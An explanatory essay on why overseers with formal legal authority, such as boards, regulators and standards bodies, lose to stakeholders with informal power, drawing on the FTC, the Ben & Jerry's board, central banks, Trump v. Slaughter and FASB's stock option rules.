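# Why safety overseers with legal authority lose to stakeholders with informal power

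## What legal authority gives an overseer and what it does not

An overseer is a person or body with a legal right to forbid, reverse or set conditions on what another organisation does. Company boards and government regulators are overseers. A standards body becomes one when a law or contract obliges others to follow its technical rules. A safety overseer might have the right to ground an aircraft, keep a drug off the market or stop the release of an AI system. Formal authority is this right to decide, and it comes from a law, charter, contract or set of bylaws.

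Overseers sometimes lose even when their formal authority is clear. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive in November 2023, yet it took him back within days of dismissing him. The employees who pressed for his return had no vote, but they had informal power, which is the ability to change an outcome without a legal right to decide it, for example by leaving, withholding money or controlling information. In such cases, real authority, meaning effective control over a decision, belongs to someone other than the people with the formal right to make it.

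In *The Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton described the proposed federal courts of the United States as the weakest branch of the new government. The executive would control the use of force and the legislature would control spending, while the courts would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and would need the executive's help even to put their judgments into effect. Hamilton's remedy was permanent tenure, so that nobody could punish judges for unwelcome rulings by removing them. Tenure protects judges but does not give courts the means to enforce their rulings, and a ruling that the executive declines to enforce changes very little.

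Many safety overseers have legal authority but depend on other people to use it. A regulator may be allowed to ban a product, but legislators set the regulator's budget, the company's engineers hold most of the facts, and someone else has to enforce the ban. All these people are stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect an organisation's decision or is affected by it.

### Why anyone obeys an overseer

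In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished power from authority. He defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority is the narrower probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. In Weber's example, a big bank that can push other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has no authority as long as it only dictates the terms of a deal, because nobody is obeying those terms as orders. Weber admitted that real cases fall along a continuum, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

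Authority in this sense needs "a certain minimum of voluntary submission". People submit out of habit, affection, self-interest or principle, but Weber thought these motives were an unreliable foundation, even combined. A lasting system also needs people to believe it is legitimate. Legitimacy here means the general perception that a body or its action is proper within a shared set of norms.

Weber sorted these beliefs into three pure types. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief because long custom sanctifies the position. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader whose heroism or exceptional character they trust. Legal authority rests on a belief in rules and in the right of those who hold office under them to give commands. Safety overseers usually have legal authority and little of the other two types. According to the introduction to the English edition of *The Theory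 of Social and Economic Organization*, officials acting outside the "sphere of competence" that the rules define are private individuals with no more authority than anybody else. A founder whom the staff trust personally may have a good deal of charismatic authority, which appears in no bylaws and which a board cannot remove by a vote.

An overseer can have plenty of formal authority, which is set out in documents, but very little authority in Weber's sense, which depends on whether people obey.

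Chester Barnard, who ran the telephone company New Jersey Bell for two decades, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He held that people accept an order only when they understand it, believe that it fits the organisation's purpose, believe that it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are able to comply.

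Nobody checks every instruction against that list. Barnard explained this by proposing that each person has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they obey without consciously questioning the authority behind them. The zone is wide when the inducements to stay in the organisation far exceed the burdens, and people who have barely enough reason to stay will accept very few orders. A good job offer from elsewhere therefore seems to narrow the zone. An overseer can also go for years without learning how wide the zone is, because routine decisions fall inside it, while a decision to halt a profitable product or remove a popular leader may well fall outside it.

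An obvious objection to Barnard's theory is that bosses have the last word. *The Concept of Authority*, an article on the theory, takes this objection seriously and looks for an answer in the work of Herbert Simon, who built on Barnard and wrote of a "zone of acceptance". On this reading, most orders fall inside the zone, and people follow them without weighing whether to comply. They weigh that choice only at the edge of the zone, where a threat of dismissal has its effect, so consent and coercion can coexist.

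*Authority Revisited* (Newport, 1967) makes a more practical objection to the theory that authority depends on subordinates accepting it. A post has its authority before anyone fills it and keeps that authority when the holder leaves, and Newport could not see how an organisation would last if its staff granted and withdrew authority at will. But Newport concludes that the formal theory cannot stand alone either. If nobody accepted the law, officials could still arrest and prosecute people until the prisons overflowed, and it is hard to see what society would gain.

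Barnard and Newport seem right, but they wrote about managers and subordinates, so their account needs amending for overseers. An overseer often commands people who do not work for it and depends on others whom it does not command. When a board replaces a chief executive, the only order to the staff is to carry on, and they can still decide not to. So an overseer needs acceptance from everyone whose cooperation its decision requires, whether or not they are anyone's subordinates.

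People accept authority for reasons besides self-interest. *The People versus Behavioral Science*, a paper that compares lay and scientific accounts of why people follow rules, reports that people comply more when they agree with what a rule requires and when they think the procedure behind it was fair. A general sense of duty can also keep them following a rule they dislike. According to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to believe, nearly two decades after his book, that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority. It is much less clear how far this applies to an investor or a minister with a great deal at stake.

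### Five forms of override

An override is any outcome in which the overseer's decision does not take effect. Calling an outcome an override does not mean the overseer was right, since overseers also make bad decisions. Overrides take five forms, and one conflict can involve several.

1. Pressure reverses the decision. In 2023 the board of IZA, a German institute with a network of more than 2,000 labour economists, picked an unpopular head for a planned merger, and he backed out after hundreds of affiliated researchers threatened to quit, as *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power* recounts.
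2. Other people replace the overseer. Several OpenAI directors resigned after the 2023 dismissal and agreed to successors whom the staff preferred.
3. Those who should carry out the decision bypass it. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from the White House and that nothing would happen.
4. Someone cuts off the overseer's money or staff. In 1980 Congress let the funding of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lapse during a fight over the agency's powers.
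5. The overseer concedes in advance, to avoid a fight that it expects to lose. In 1980 the FTC also sent Congress a letter setting out limits on its own power to call a business practice unfair.

The FTC polices deceptive and unfair business practices in the United States. In 1978 it proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what advertising is for, along with advertising to older children for the foods that are worst for their teeth. The proposal drew more than 60,000 pages of written comments (Beales 2004, *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*). The industries that the agency had been scrutinising had informal power but no vote on its rules, so they concentrated on the three-year bill by which Congress authorised the agency. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel 1981) calls this bill the agency's "Achilles' heel".

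Timing helped the FTC's opponents. On April 25, 1980, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti issued an opinion that an agency without appropriated money could not lawfully keep operating. Until then, agencies in that position had carried on. The FTC's money ran out five days later. According to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025), some members of the House insisted on withholding funds until the president signed a law limiting the agency's authority, and almost all of its 1,600 employees had to stop work. The closure lasted only one day, but the law barred the FTC from using unfairness as the ground for its children's advertising rule or anything substantially similar. In 1981 the agency's staff recommended dropping the whole proceeding, and the commission did.

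Congress had the legal authority to do this, and the industries used their informal power to get Congress to use it. Anyone who had read only the FTC's own powers would have missed the danger.

It is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to pressure. Beales was not a neutral historian, since in 2004 he ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau and was warning against new limits on food advertising. He argues that skilled lobbying does not explain the reaction, because people widely saw the proposal as gross overreach. Even *The Washington Post*, usually friendly to an active FTC, wrote that the rule would make the agency "a great national nanny". The staff's final report called advertising to children a legitimate cause for concern but found no workable rule. By then Congress had barred the FTC from basing such a rule on unfairness, so the proposal was never judged on its merits alone.

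The FTC also made a less visible concession of its own. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott refers to the commission's effort to rescue its unfairness authority from the "hostile forces" that the children's advertising proceeding had unleashed. The FTC's 1980 letter set out a test under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not offset. Congress later wrote the test into law. The FTC appears to have given up part of a power to keep the rest. The example is imperfect because the FTC was already in open conflict with Congress that year. A purer case would be a rule that officials never proposed, but such cases are very hard to document.

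The FTC wanted to restrict the advertising, and other people stopped it. This was not capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The difference matters when trying to repair an overseer, because a secure budget helps one that wants to act but does not fix one that has been captured. From outside, the two are hardest to tell apart when an overseer concedes in advance, since nothing happens in either case. One test is to ask what its members would have decided if nobody could have punished them for it, although years of conceding may change the answer. Theories of capture try to explain how that change happens.

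### Why famous cases give no base rate

People learn about overrides mostly from public fights, and such fights may be unusual. Beales calls Congress's reaction to the FTC "extremely unusual", and the closing of a single agency over its policies "almost unprecedented". Collier Shannon Scott describes the ban on the rule as "a rare rebuke". Clarkson and Muris, who studied the FTC's attempts to change how states license occupations, judged that Congress could effectively control the agency only in the rare event of a hostile political environment.

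These writers say that open punishment is rare, which does not mean that overseers nearly always get their way, because an overseer can concede in advance. Such a concession leaves no vote or resignation letter, perhaps only a draft that nobody circulated. An overseer's successes can be just as hard to see. Hamilton expected that legislators who foresaw objections from the courts would soften unjust bills before passing them, and thought this would shape American government more than most people realised. Similarly, a company that drops a dangerous plan because the regulator would obviously refuse it leaves no record of the regulator's influence.

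The public record can badly mislead. Suppose two regulators would each make 100 decisions if nobody pressured them. The first drops 40 for fear of a fight and issues the other 60, of which 55 take effect quietly and 5 cause public battles. It loses 4 of those battles. The second issues all 100, of which 95 take effect quietly and 5 cause public battles, and it also loses 4. Counting the dropped decisions, the first regulator was overridden 44 times and the second 4 times, but a newspaper reader would see 5 fights and 4 defeats for each.

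The FTC, OpenAI and other well-known cases are good evidence of how an override works once it starts, because they show who withheld what and which legal provision let them do it. But we can't infer from them how often overrides happen or how likely a particular overseer is to lose its next dispute.

### The order of the checks

People designing, joining or assessing an overseer can look for those mechanisms before a conflict begins. A sensible order is to start with what they can look up and end with what is hardest to know in advance.

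1. Read the legal powers. What may the overseer forbid, and who may lawfully undo its decision, remove its members or cut its budget? The FTC's three-year bill would have turned up here.
2. List the stakeholders and work out which of them decision-makers will put first. The salience model does this by ranking their claims on power, legitimacy and urgency.
3. Find out who depends on whom. A threat to leave or to stop paying is only as strong as the need for what would go, and that need shrinks if there is another supplier.
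4. Check the evidence and the time. An overseer that gets all its facts from the organisation it is judging, or gets them a day before the launch, may have a veto that it cannot sensibly use.
5. Ask who has to accept the decision for it to take effect, and whether they would. This comes last because the answer depends on much of what the earlier checks turn up, including what people stand to lose and whether they have anywhere else to go.

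## Listing the overseer's legal powers and who may lawfully undo them

For the first check, a reader needs only the statute or charter that created the overseer, its bylaws, and any contract it relies on. Six questions cover most of what the reader has to find in them.

1. What may the overseer forbid, and whose actions does that cover?
2. Who appoints its members, and who can remove them?
3. Who sets its budget, and who actually sends the money?
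4. Who can amend its charter or bylaws, and could an amendment disqualify members who are already serving?
5. Who hears appeals against its decisions?
6. Who can go to court to enforce its rights?

No document mentions every power, so it also pays to find out who holds the ones left over.

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, is a good test case for these questions. It protected a social mission rather than safety, but it had a legal right to restrain a company whose owner had money at stake. Few overseers have had stronger formal protection, yet by late January 2026 the board had no independent directors left.

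### What the board could forbid and what Unilever kept

Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) gives the fullest account of the case and uses it to argue against insulating such boards from investors. Fried was an expert witness in a connected arbitration. The former directors and the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation give the other side's version in a court brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The brief is just as partisan, and much of it consists of allegations not yet tested at trial.

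Unilever, the British consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and became its only shareholder. To win the deal, it accepted an eleven-member board on which nine "Class I" directors would choose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of the nine only if a majority of them asked it to. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, thought the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark, launching a product or approving an advertisement if a majority reasonably judged that this would damage the brand's essential integrity. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable donations.

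Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations, and for anything the documents did not assign to the board. It appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two board members, and directed every employee through the chief executive. The promise to keep donating covered at least ten years, so whether it still applied could be disputed from 2010 onwards. The merger agreement, which the Ben & Jerry's co-founder attached to Cohen (2022), *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, allowed the bylaws to be changed in any way the bylaws themselves or the law provided.

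The least clear point was who could enforce the board's rights. The parties to the agreement were two Unilever companies and Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned once the merger went through. If Unilever broke its promises, the injured party would be its own subsidiary. The agreement also seems to have named no one to settle disputes out of court about where the social mission ended and operations began.

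### The Israeli licence

For twenty years the two sides mostly kept their quarrels private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would betray the social mission and, by the board's account, Unilever backed down. So the board had some real authority, though nobody had tested it on a decision that could cost Unilever billions.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank by not renewing the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The licence ran until the end of 2022.

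The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, undid part of the board's decision by adding a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this and told NBC News so, but the people who ran the company's website worked for the chief executive.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, but Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the Ben & Jerry's dispute. In June 2022, six months before Zinger was due to lose his licence, Unilever settled with him by transferring to him the rights he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, including rights to the brand's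 Hebrew and Arabic names.

Unilever relied on its control of finance and operations. It also acted directly instead of through the chief executive, whose actions the board could veto. But another clause forbade Unilever from preventing the board from fulfilling its obligations. In the *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), the directors argued that Unilever could not make such a deal without the consent of the board, which the contract had charged with protecting the brand.

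Fried and Reiter think the board had overreached, because the company's historical mission concerned causes such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, its articles called that mission "nonpartisan", and it had sold ice cream in Israel for decades. The directors answer that they had regulated licensing on human rights grounds before and that Unilever at first supported the decision. The trouble with the agreement is that both readings are arguable. A trademark licence is both an operational matter and a brand matter, so two parties had "primary responsibility" for it. The party that holds the assets can then act first and leave the other to sue.

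### Lawsuits, donations and the chief executive

The board sued in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably withhold its consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. When Unilever refused consent again that year, the directors went back to court.

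In a new lawsuit in November 2024, they accused Unilever of blocking four statements about Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members personally. They later added that Unilever had stopped a post criticising Donald Trump at the start of his second term. Unilever denied censoring anyone.

In March 2025 Unilever told the board it meant to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever. The agreement entitled the board only to be consulted. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation, Unilever allowed four days for this consultation, a year after an executive had warned Stever, "You need to fix your board." Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. If the directors' version is right, the power to appoint a chief executive also gave Unilever a way to punish anyone who cooperated with the overseer, without acting against the overseer itself.

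The board had the right to divide Ben & Jerry's donations among recipients, but it did not control whether the money was sent. Ben & Jerry's had been giving its foundation about $5 million a year, and in April 2025 Unilever reportedly threatened to stop unless the foundation agreed to a rapid audit. Unilever cut off the funding in June, saying the trustees "have continued to resist basic oversight". The foundation says that this was the first audit in 24 years, that Unilever demanded it only after the directors had expanded their lawsuit, and that the auditors found no wrongdoing. The dispute continued under a new owner. Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, reported the foundation's warning in July 2026 alongside the new owner's statement that it was "firmly committed" to providing funds.

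### New rules about who could serve

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's parent. According to the directors, Magnum had told investors that the board's special position would not change. Within about ten days of the spin-off, Magnum amended the bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years of service, including years already served. Mittal lost her seat at once, and two others had until the end of the year. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and those who remained resigned rather than sign. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the eight members were gone, leaving two with ties to Magnum and Unilever.

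The agreement barred the owner from removing a Class I director against the wishes of the others. Magnum says it removed nobody and only changed the eligibility rules, which some directors then no longer met. The former directors say this amounts to removal, and argue that a bylaw should not be able to cancel a promise in a contract. Their argument seems strong, but they were no longer on the board when they made it.

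Magnum describes the changes as standard governance and "wholly aligned with the merger agreement," according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. It also accuses Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) gives the directors' 26-page reply to earlier accusations.

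On August 21, 2026, a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026), he did so mainly because the merger agreement gave the Class I directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. Castel conceded that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue (quoted in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, DairyReporter, 2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the legality of the term limit remains undecided. They may also sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed.

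Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation. Its co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave it the right governance under the merger agreement. According to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, the new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and free speech. They may well be independent-minded. But even if the old directors eventually regain their seats, Zinger will presumably still own his business, and the decision that started the fight will still have failed.

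### Whether legal independence predicts actual independence

Ben & Jerry's is only one case, famous because it went wrong. Several researchers have compared larger groups of overseers to see whether legal independence brings actual independence, meaning how far an overseer makes decisions without outside direction.

Central banks are a useful example because governments often want lower interest rates than a central bank thinks wise. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied the central bank laws of 72 countries over four decades. They scored each law from 0 to 1 on sixteen features, including how the governor gets and loses the job. A law that let the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally got zero for that feature. They also surveyed specialists in 23 countries and counted how often governors actually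 changed.

In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, and the turnover of governors was a better guide. Turnover is the average number of changes of governor per year, so a rate of 0.25 means that governors last four years on average. The researchers treated rates above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 as a warning sign, because at those rates governors tend not to outlast the politicians who chose them. In Argentina, governors had a legal term of four years, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

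Turnover is still a crude measure of independence. Runaway inflation may itself cause turnover if a governor loses the job over it. A governor who always does what the minister wants can stay for decades and look independent. Turnover can also rise too late to serve as a warning. Mittal had sat on the Ben & Jerry's board since 2008, and departures would have shown little sign of trouble until most of the directors left within about six weeks.

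Maggetti (2007), in *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, studied sixteen regulators in Western Europe and concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The study used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency one score from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs among the legally independent agencies and another for how far it belongs among the actually independent ones. If legal independence were sufficient, no agency would score lower in practice than in law, so an agency with 0.8 in law and 0.4 in practice is evidence against sufficiency. If it were necessary, no agency would score higher in practice than in law, so one with 0.3 in law and 0.7 in practice is evidence against necessity. An agency's age, the number of political actors who could block a change in the law, and its ties to regulators in other countries also seemed to matter.

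*Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) is more encouraging. It compared regulatory agencies statistically and found that more legal independence tended to bring more actual independence. This doesn't contradict Maggetti, because the tendency can hold even if some agencies with little legal independence are independent in practice and some with a lot of it are not.

Together, these studies suggest that good legal protection improves an overseer's chances, probably most where powerful people are used to obeying the law. They are much less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular overseer. For that, it is better to answer the six questions and then check whether anyone has ever used the powers identified.

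### Dismissing commissioners in US law

A court can also remove legal protection by changing its interpretation of the law. This happened in June 2026 to the US Federal Trade Commission, which had earlier lost its fight over children's advertising when Congress used its control of the agency's money and powers. This time the threat came from the president's power of dismissal.

*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) covers the history of the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the president from dismissing a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The court seemed to go the other way in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, who died soon afterwards,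 and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The court held that Congress could limit the grounds for dismissing FTC commissioners to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", because the agency's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and so was not executive.

Congress used similar wording for dozens of other agencies. The court grew doubtful from the 1980s onwards. In 1988 it remarked that the modern FTC was at least partly executive, and between 2010 and 2024 it narrowed the exception without abolishing it.

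In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He explained in his letters, which NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes, that keeping them on would be "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". The letters contained no accusation of neglect or malfeasance. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

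On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses part of it must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the court counted all three as executive. Justice Sotomayor's dissent objected that no clause of the Constitution specifically deals with removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

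The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. They include people who protect the public from unsafe products (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court kept Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, concerning the administration's failure to let the governor answer the accusations against her. A newly created safety regulator would have no comparable tradition to justify the same protection.

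Congress can probably no longer give a new US regulator the power to block a product's release and also protect its members from dismissal by the president. The Supreme Court treats acting against private parties under a mandate from Congress as executive power, and forbidding a company to release a product is surely that. Roberts did leave room for independent agencies that assist Congress with its own work, in a passage that Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes, so Congress could perhaps protect the members of a body that only investigates and reports.

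Congress can still require Senate consent to appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority. These rules make it harder for a president to use an agency, but they also make it harder for the agency to do anything. A president who can dismiss members at will can dismiss enough of them to leave it unable to act.

The effect of leaving a commission without enough members to act depends on whether companies need its approval before selling a product. If they may sell the product until the commission bans it, an impatient company benefits from the empty seats. If they need approval first, as drug makers do, the empty seats keep the product off the market. The industry then has a reason to want the seats filled, though it may care a good deal about who fills them.

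## Ranking the stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency

Reading an overseer's legal powers usually produces a long list of people who could undo its decisions, but most of them will never try. The second check is to work out whose claims the decision-makers will put first. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) presents the best-known method, which ranks stakeholders by salience, the priority that decision-makers give to their claims.

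A broad definition of "stakeholder" covers almost everybody, which is more people than managers can attend to. The model is meant to predict whom managers notice, not whom they should notice, so a claim can rank low and still be right.

### Three attributes and seven classes

Salience depends on power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to get people to do something they would not otherwise have done. Mitchell and colleagues followed the sociologist Amitai Etzioni in dividing it by the means it uses. Coercive power works through force or restraint, as when a court issues an order that the police will enforce. Utilitarian power works through money and other material resources, as when a bank can call in a loan. Normative power works through symbols such as prestige and esteem. A famous scientist has some normative power over a company that would hate her to criticise it in public.

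Legitimacy again means being generally seen as proper. The definition comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman, who also sorted legitimacy into types by people's reasons for approving. An urgent claim is both time-sensitive and critical to whoever makes it. For example, a supplier has an urgent claim if it will go bankrupt on Friday unless a customer pays its invoice, but not if it would merely like the money sooner.

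Combining the attributes gives seven classes of stakeholder. The names and the predicted salience come from the model, while the examples are only illustrations.

| Class | Attributes | Predicted salience | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | A billionaire who could pay for a lawsuit but has no interest in the dispute |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | An advisory panel whose reports nobody has to act on |
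| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone protester outside the head office |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Moderate | The committee that sets an agency's budget, in a quiet year |
| Dangerous | Power and urgency | Moderate | A hacker who will publish stolen files on Friday |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Moderate | Families living beside a leaking chemical plant |
| Definitive | All three | High | A company's main lender in the week the loan falls due |

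The central prediction is that stakeholders become more salient the more of the three attributes, power, legitimacy and urgency, managers think they have. Someone with none of the three is not a stakeholder. Stakeholders gain no salience from an attribute that managers overlook, but may gain a lot from one that managers wrongly believe they have. Stakeholders can also have power without knowing it, or know they have it and choose not to use it.

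Stakeholders can gain or lose these attributes. Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of the African National Congress, which opposed white rule in South Africa. The country's rulers at first saw it as having only an urgent claim. Using force gave it power and made it "dangerous" in the model's sense, but did not bring success. It became a definitive stakeholder only after it had gained legitimacy and investors around the world had used their own influence to support its cause.

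### The overseer as one claimant among several

The model predicts managers' attention. It does not predict who wins a conflict, so using it on overseers extends it in two ways.

One change is to take the point of view of the person who must carry out the overseer's decision, such as a chief executive, an engineer or a minister, instead of the overseer's. To that person, the overseer is one claimant competing with all the others. The other change is to assume that claimants with higher salience more often get what they want. This is plausible but not always true, since a manager can give a blackmailer full attention and still refuse to pay.

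Many overseers look weak by this ranking. The law gives them legitimacy. It may also give them the power to impose a ban, but that power counts for little if using it requires other people's cooperation, or if a ban is so drastic that nobody expects one. They also tend to lack urgency. An unsafe product might hurt someone next year or never, whereas the people who want to sell it have a launch date. An overseer with statutory authority can therefore end up in the discretionary class with the advisory panel, facing opponents who hold all three attributes.

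The comparison changes when a company needs the overseer's permission to sell its products, as drug makers do, because the company's urgency then adds to the overseer's power.

### Employee stock options, 1993 to 2004

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes accounting rules for American companies. It counts as an overseer because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, requires listed companies to follow FASB's standards "unless the Commission provides otherwise" (SEC, 2005). Congress can overrule both bodies by passing a law. FASB protects investors rather than physical safety, but it is a useful case because it tried to impose much the same rule twice, losing in 1994 and winning in 2004.

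The rule concerned stock options, which give employees the right to buy their company's shares later at a price set when the options are granted. Suppose the shares trade at $50 and the company grants options to buy at $50. Under a standard from 1972, the cost to the company was the market price on that day minus the option price, which is zero. But the option has value, because the employee gains $30 if the shares rise to $80 and can choose not to buy if they fall to $20. If investors would pay $15 for such an option, a company that grants a million of them has given away $15 million and reported no expense. FASB (1995) also pointed out that options that depended on an employee's performance typically did count as a cost, even when they were worth less than the options that counted as free.

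In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of the options they granted and eventually deduct it from their profits. Opposition had already begun. In April, BioCentury's *Revving up against FASB rule* (1993) reported that companies would have three years to lobby and that many observers expected them to succeed.

*Bigger than Enron*, a television documentary by Smith and Shaffer, cites a Merrill Lynch study which found that FASB's proposed rule on stock options would have cut profits at leading technology companies by an average of 60 percent. The board received more than 500 letters, and the six largest accounting firms jointly expressed their concerns, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. At a hearing in March 1994, Home Depot's chairman, Bernard Marcus, said his company would stop offering employees options if the rule passed. The Los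 Angeles Times' *Accounting Change Sparks Heated Debate* (1994) quotes him telling the board, "I care about creating jobs." Later that month, Silicon Valley employees rallied against FASB. A memo advertising the rally blamed "7 Bureaucrats", the board's seven members.

The companies' best ally was Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut. In November 1993 his office announced that he wanted the SEC to take over the issue from FASB and resolve it (Senator Lieberman's office, 1993). According to the magazine CFO, he and other opponents also threatened the board's funding. The campaign therefore combined utilitarian power, in threats to money and jobs, with normative power, in the argument that FASB was endangering an industry the country was proud of.

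On May 3, 1994, the Senate held two nonbinding votes on FASB. It approved a statement on the protection of accounting principles by 94 to 2, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*. It then voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to leave the treatment of stock options alone. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98* shows that all nine opponents were Democrats. At least 82 senators must have voted for both measures.

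FASB's chairman, Beresford (1994), wrote to Senator Carl Levin that he was heartened by the earlier vote that the Senate should respect the board's independence. He also explained that the board would not argue about jobs because it had "neither the mandate nor the competence" to judge whether the predicted economic damage would happen, or whether it would be bad. Its job was to provide neutral information. This principle is a good one for a standards body and probably the main source of FASB's legitimacy, but it left the board without a reply to the argument senators cared about most.

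The proposal's opponents also had urgency on their side. Lieberman and Senator Barbara Boxer complained in May that a final decision would slip past the end of 1994. Beresford answered that the board's procedures, which resembled those of a federal agency, required it to consider every issue anyone had raised, and that it could not cut them short just because the proposal was unpopular. A fair process took time, which opponents could use to lobby.

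The Republicans won the House of Representatives that autumn and the threats grew. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, agreed with FASB about options. But he feared that Congress would pass a law curbing the board, and he urged the board to give way, which it did in December 1994. The final standard, published in October 1995, encouraged companies to deduct the value of options from profits but required them only to disclose it in the notes to their accounts.

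FASB admitted in the standard itself that the dispute had come to threaten the future of private standard-setting, and that it had chosen disclosure to end a "divisive debate" while still believing that deduction was better accounting. It also took care not to endorse arguments it had rejected, such as the claim that options granted at the market price were worth nothing. Two of the seven board members dissented and said they would have accepted the standard if it had made deduction compulsory.

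In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and several others followed. Critics argued that option packages had tempted executives to inflate their share prices. Some companies began deducting the cost of options voluntarily, to show their accounts were honest. By August 2004, 753 companies were doing so, according to *Congress Enters The Options Debate...Uh-Oh!* (Fox, 2004). FASB again proposed making this compulsory.

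The technology companies also lobbied again. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the requirement to options for a company's five top executives until someone had studied the economic effects. But the Senate never took it up. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) attributes this mainly to opposition from Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and also to a shortage of time. FASB issued the compulsory rule on December 16, and the SEC's chief accountant praised it the same day (SEC, 2004).

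The table below scores each party as it might have looked to the chairman of the SEC, whose backing gave FASB's rules their force.

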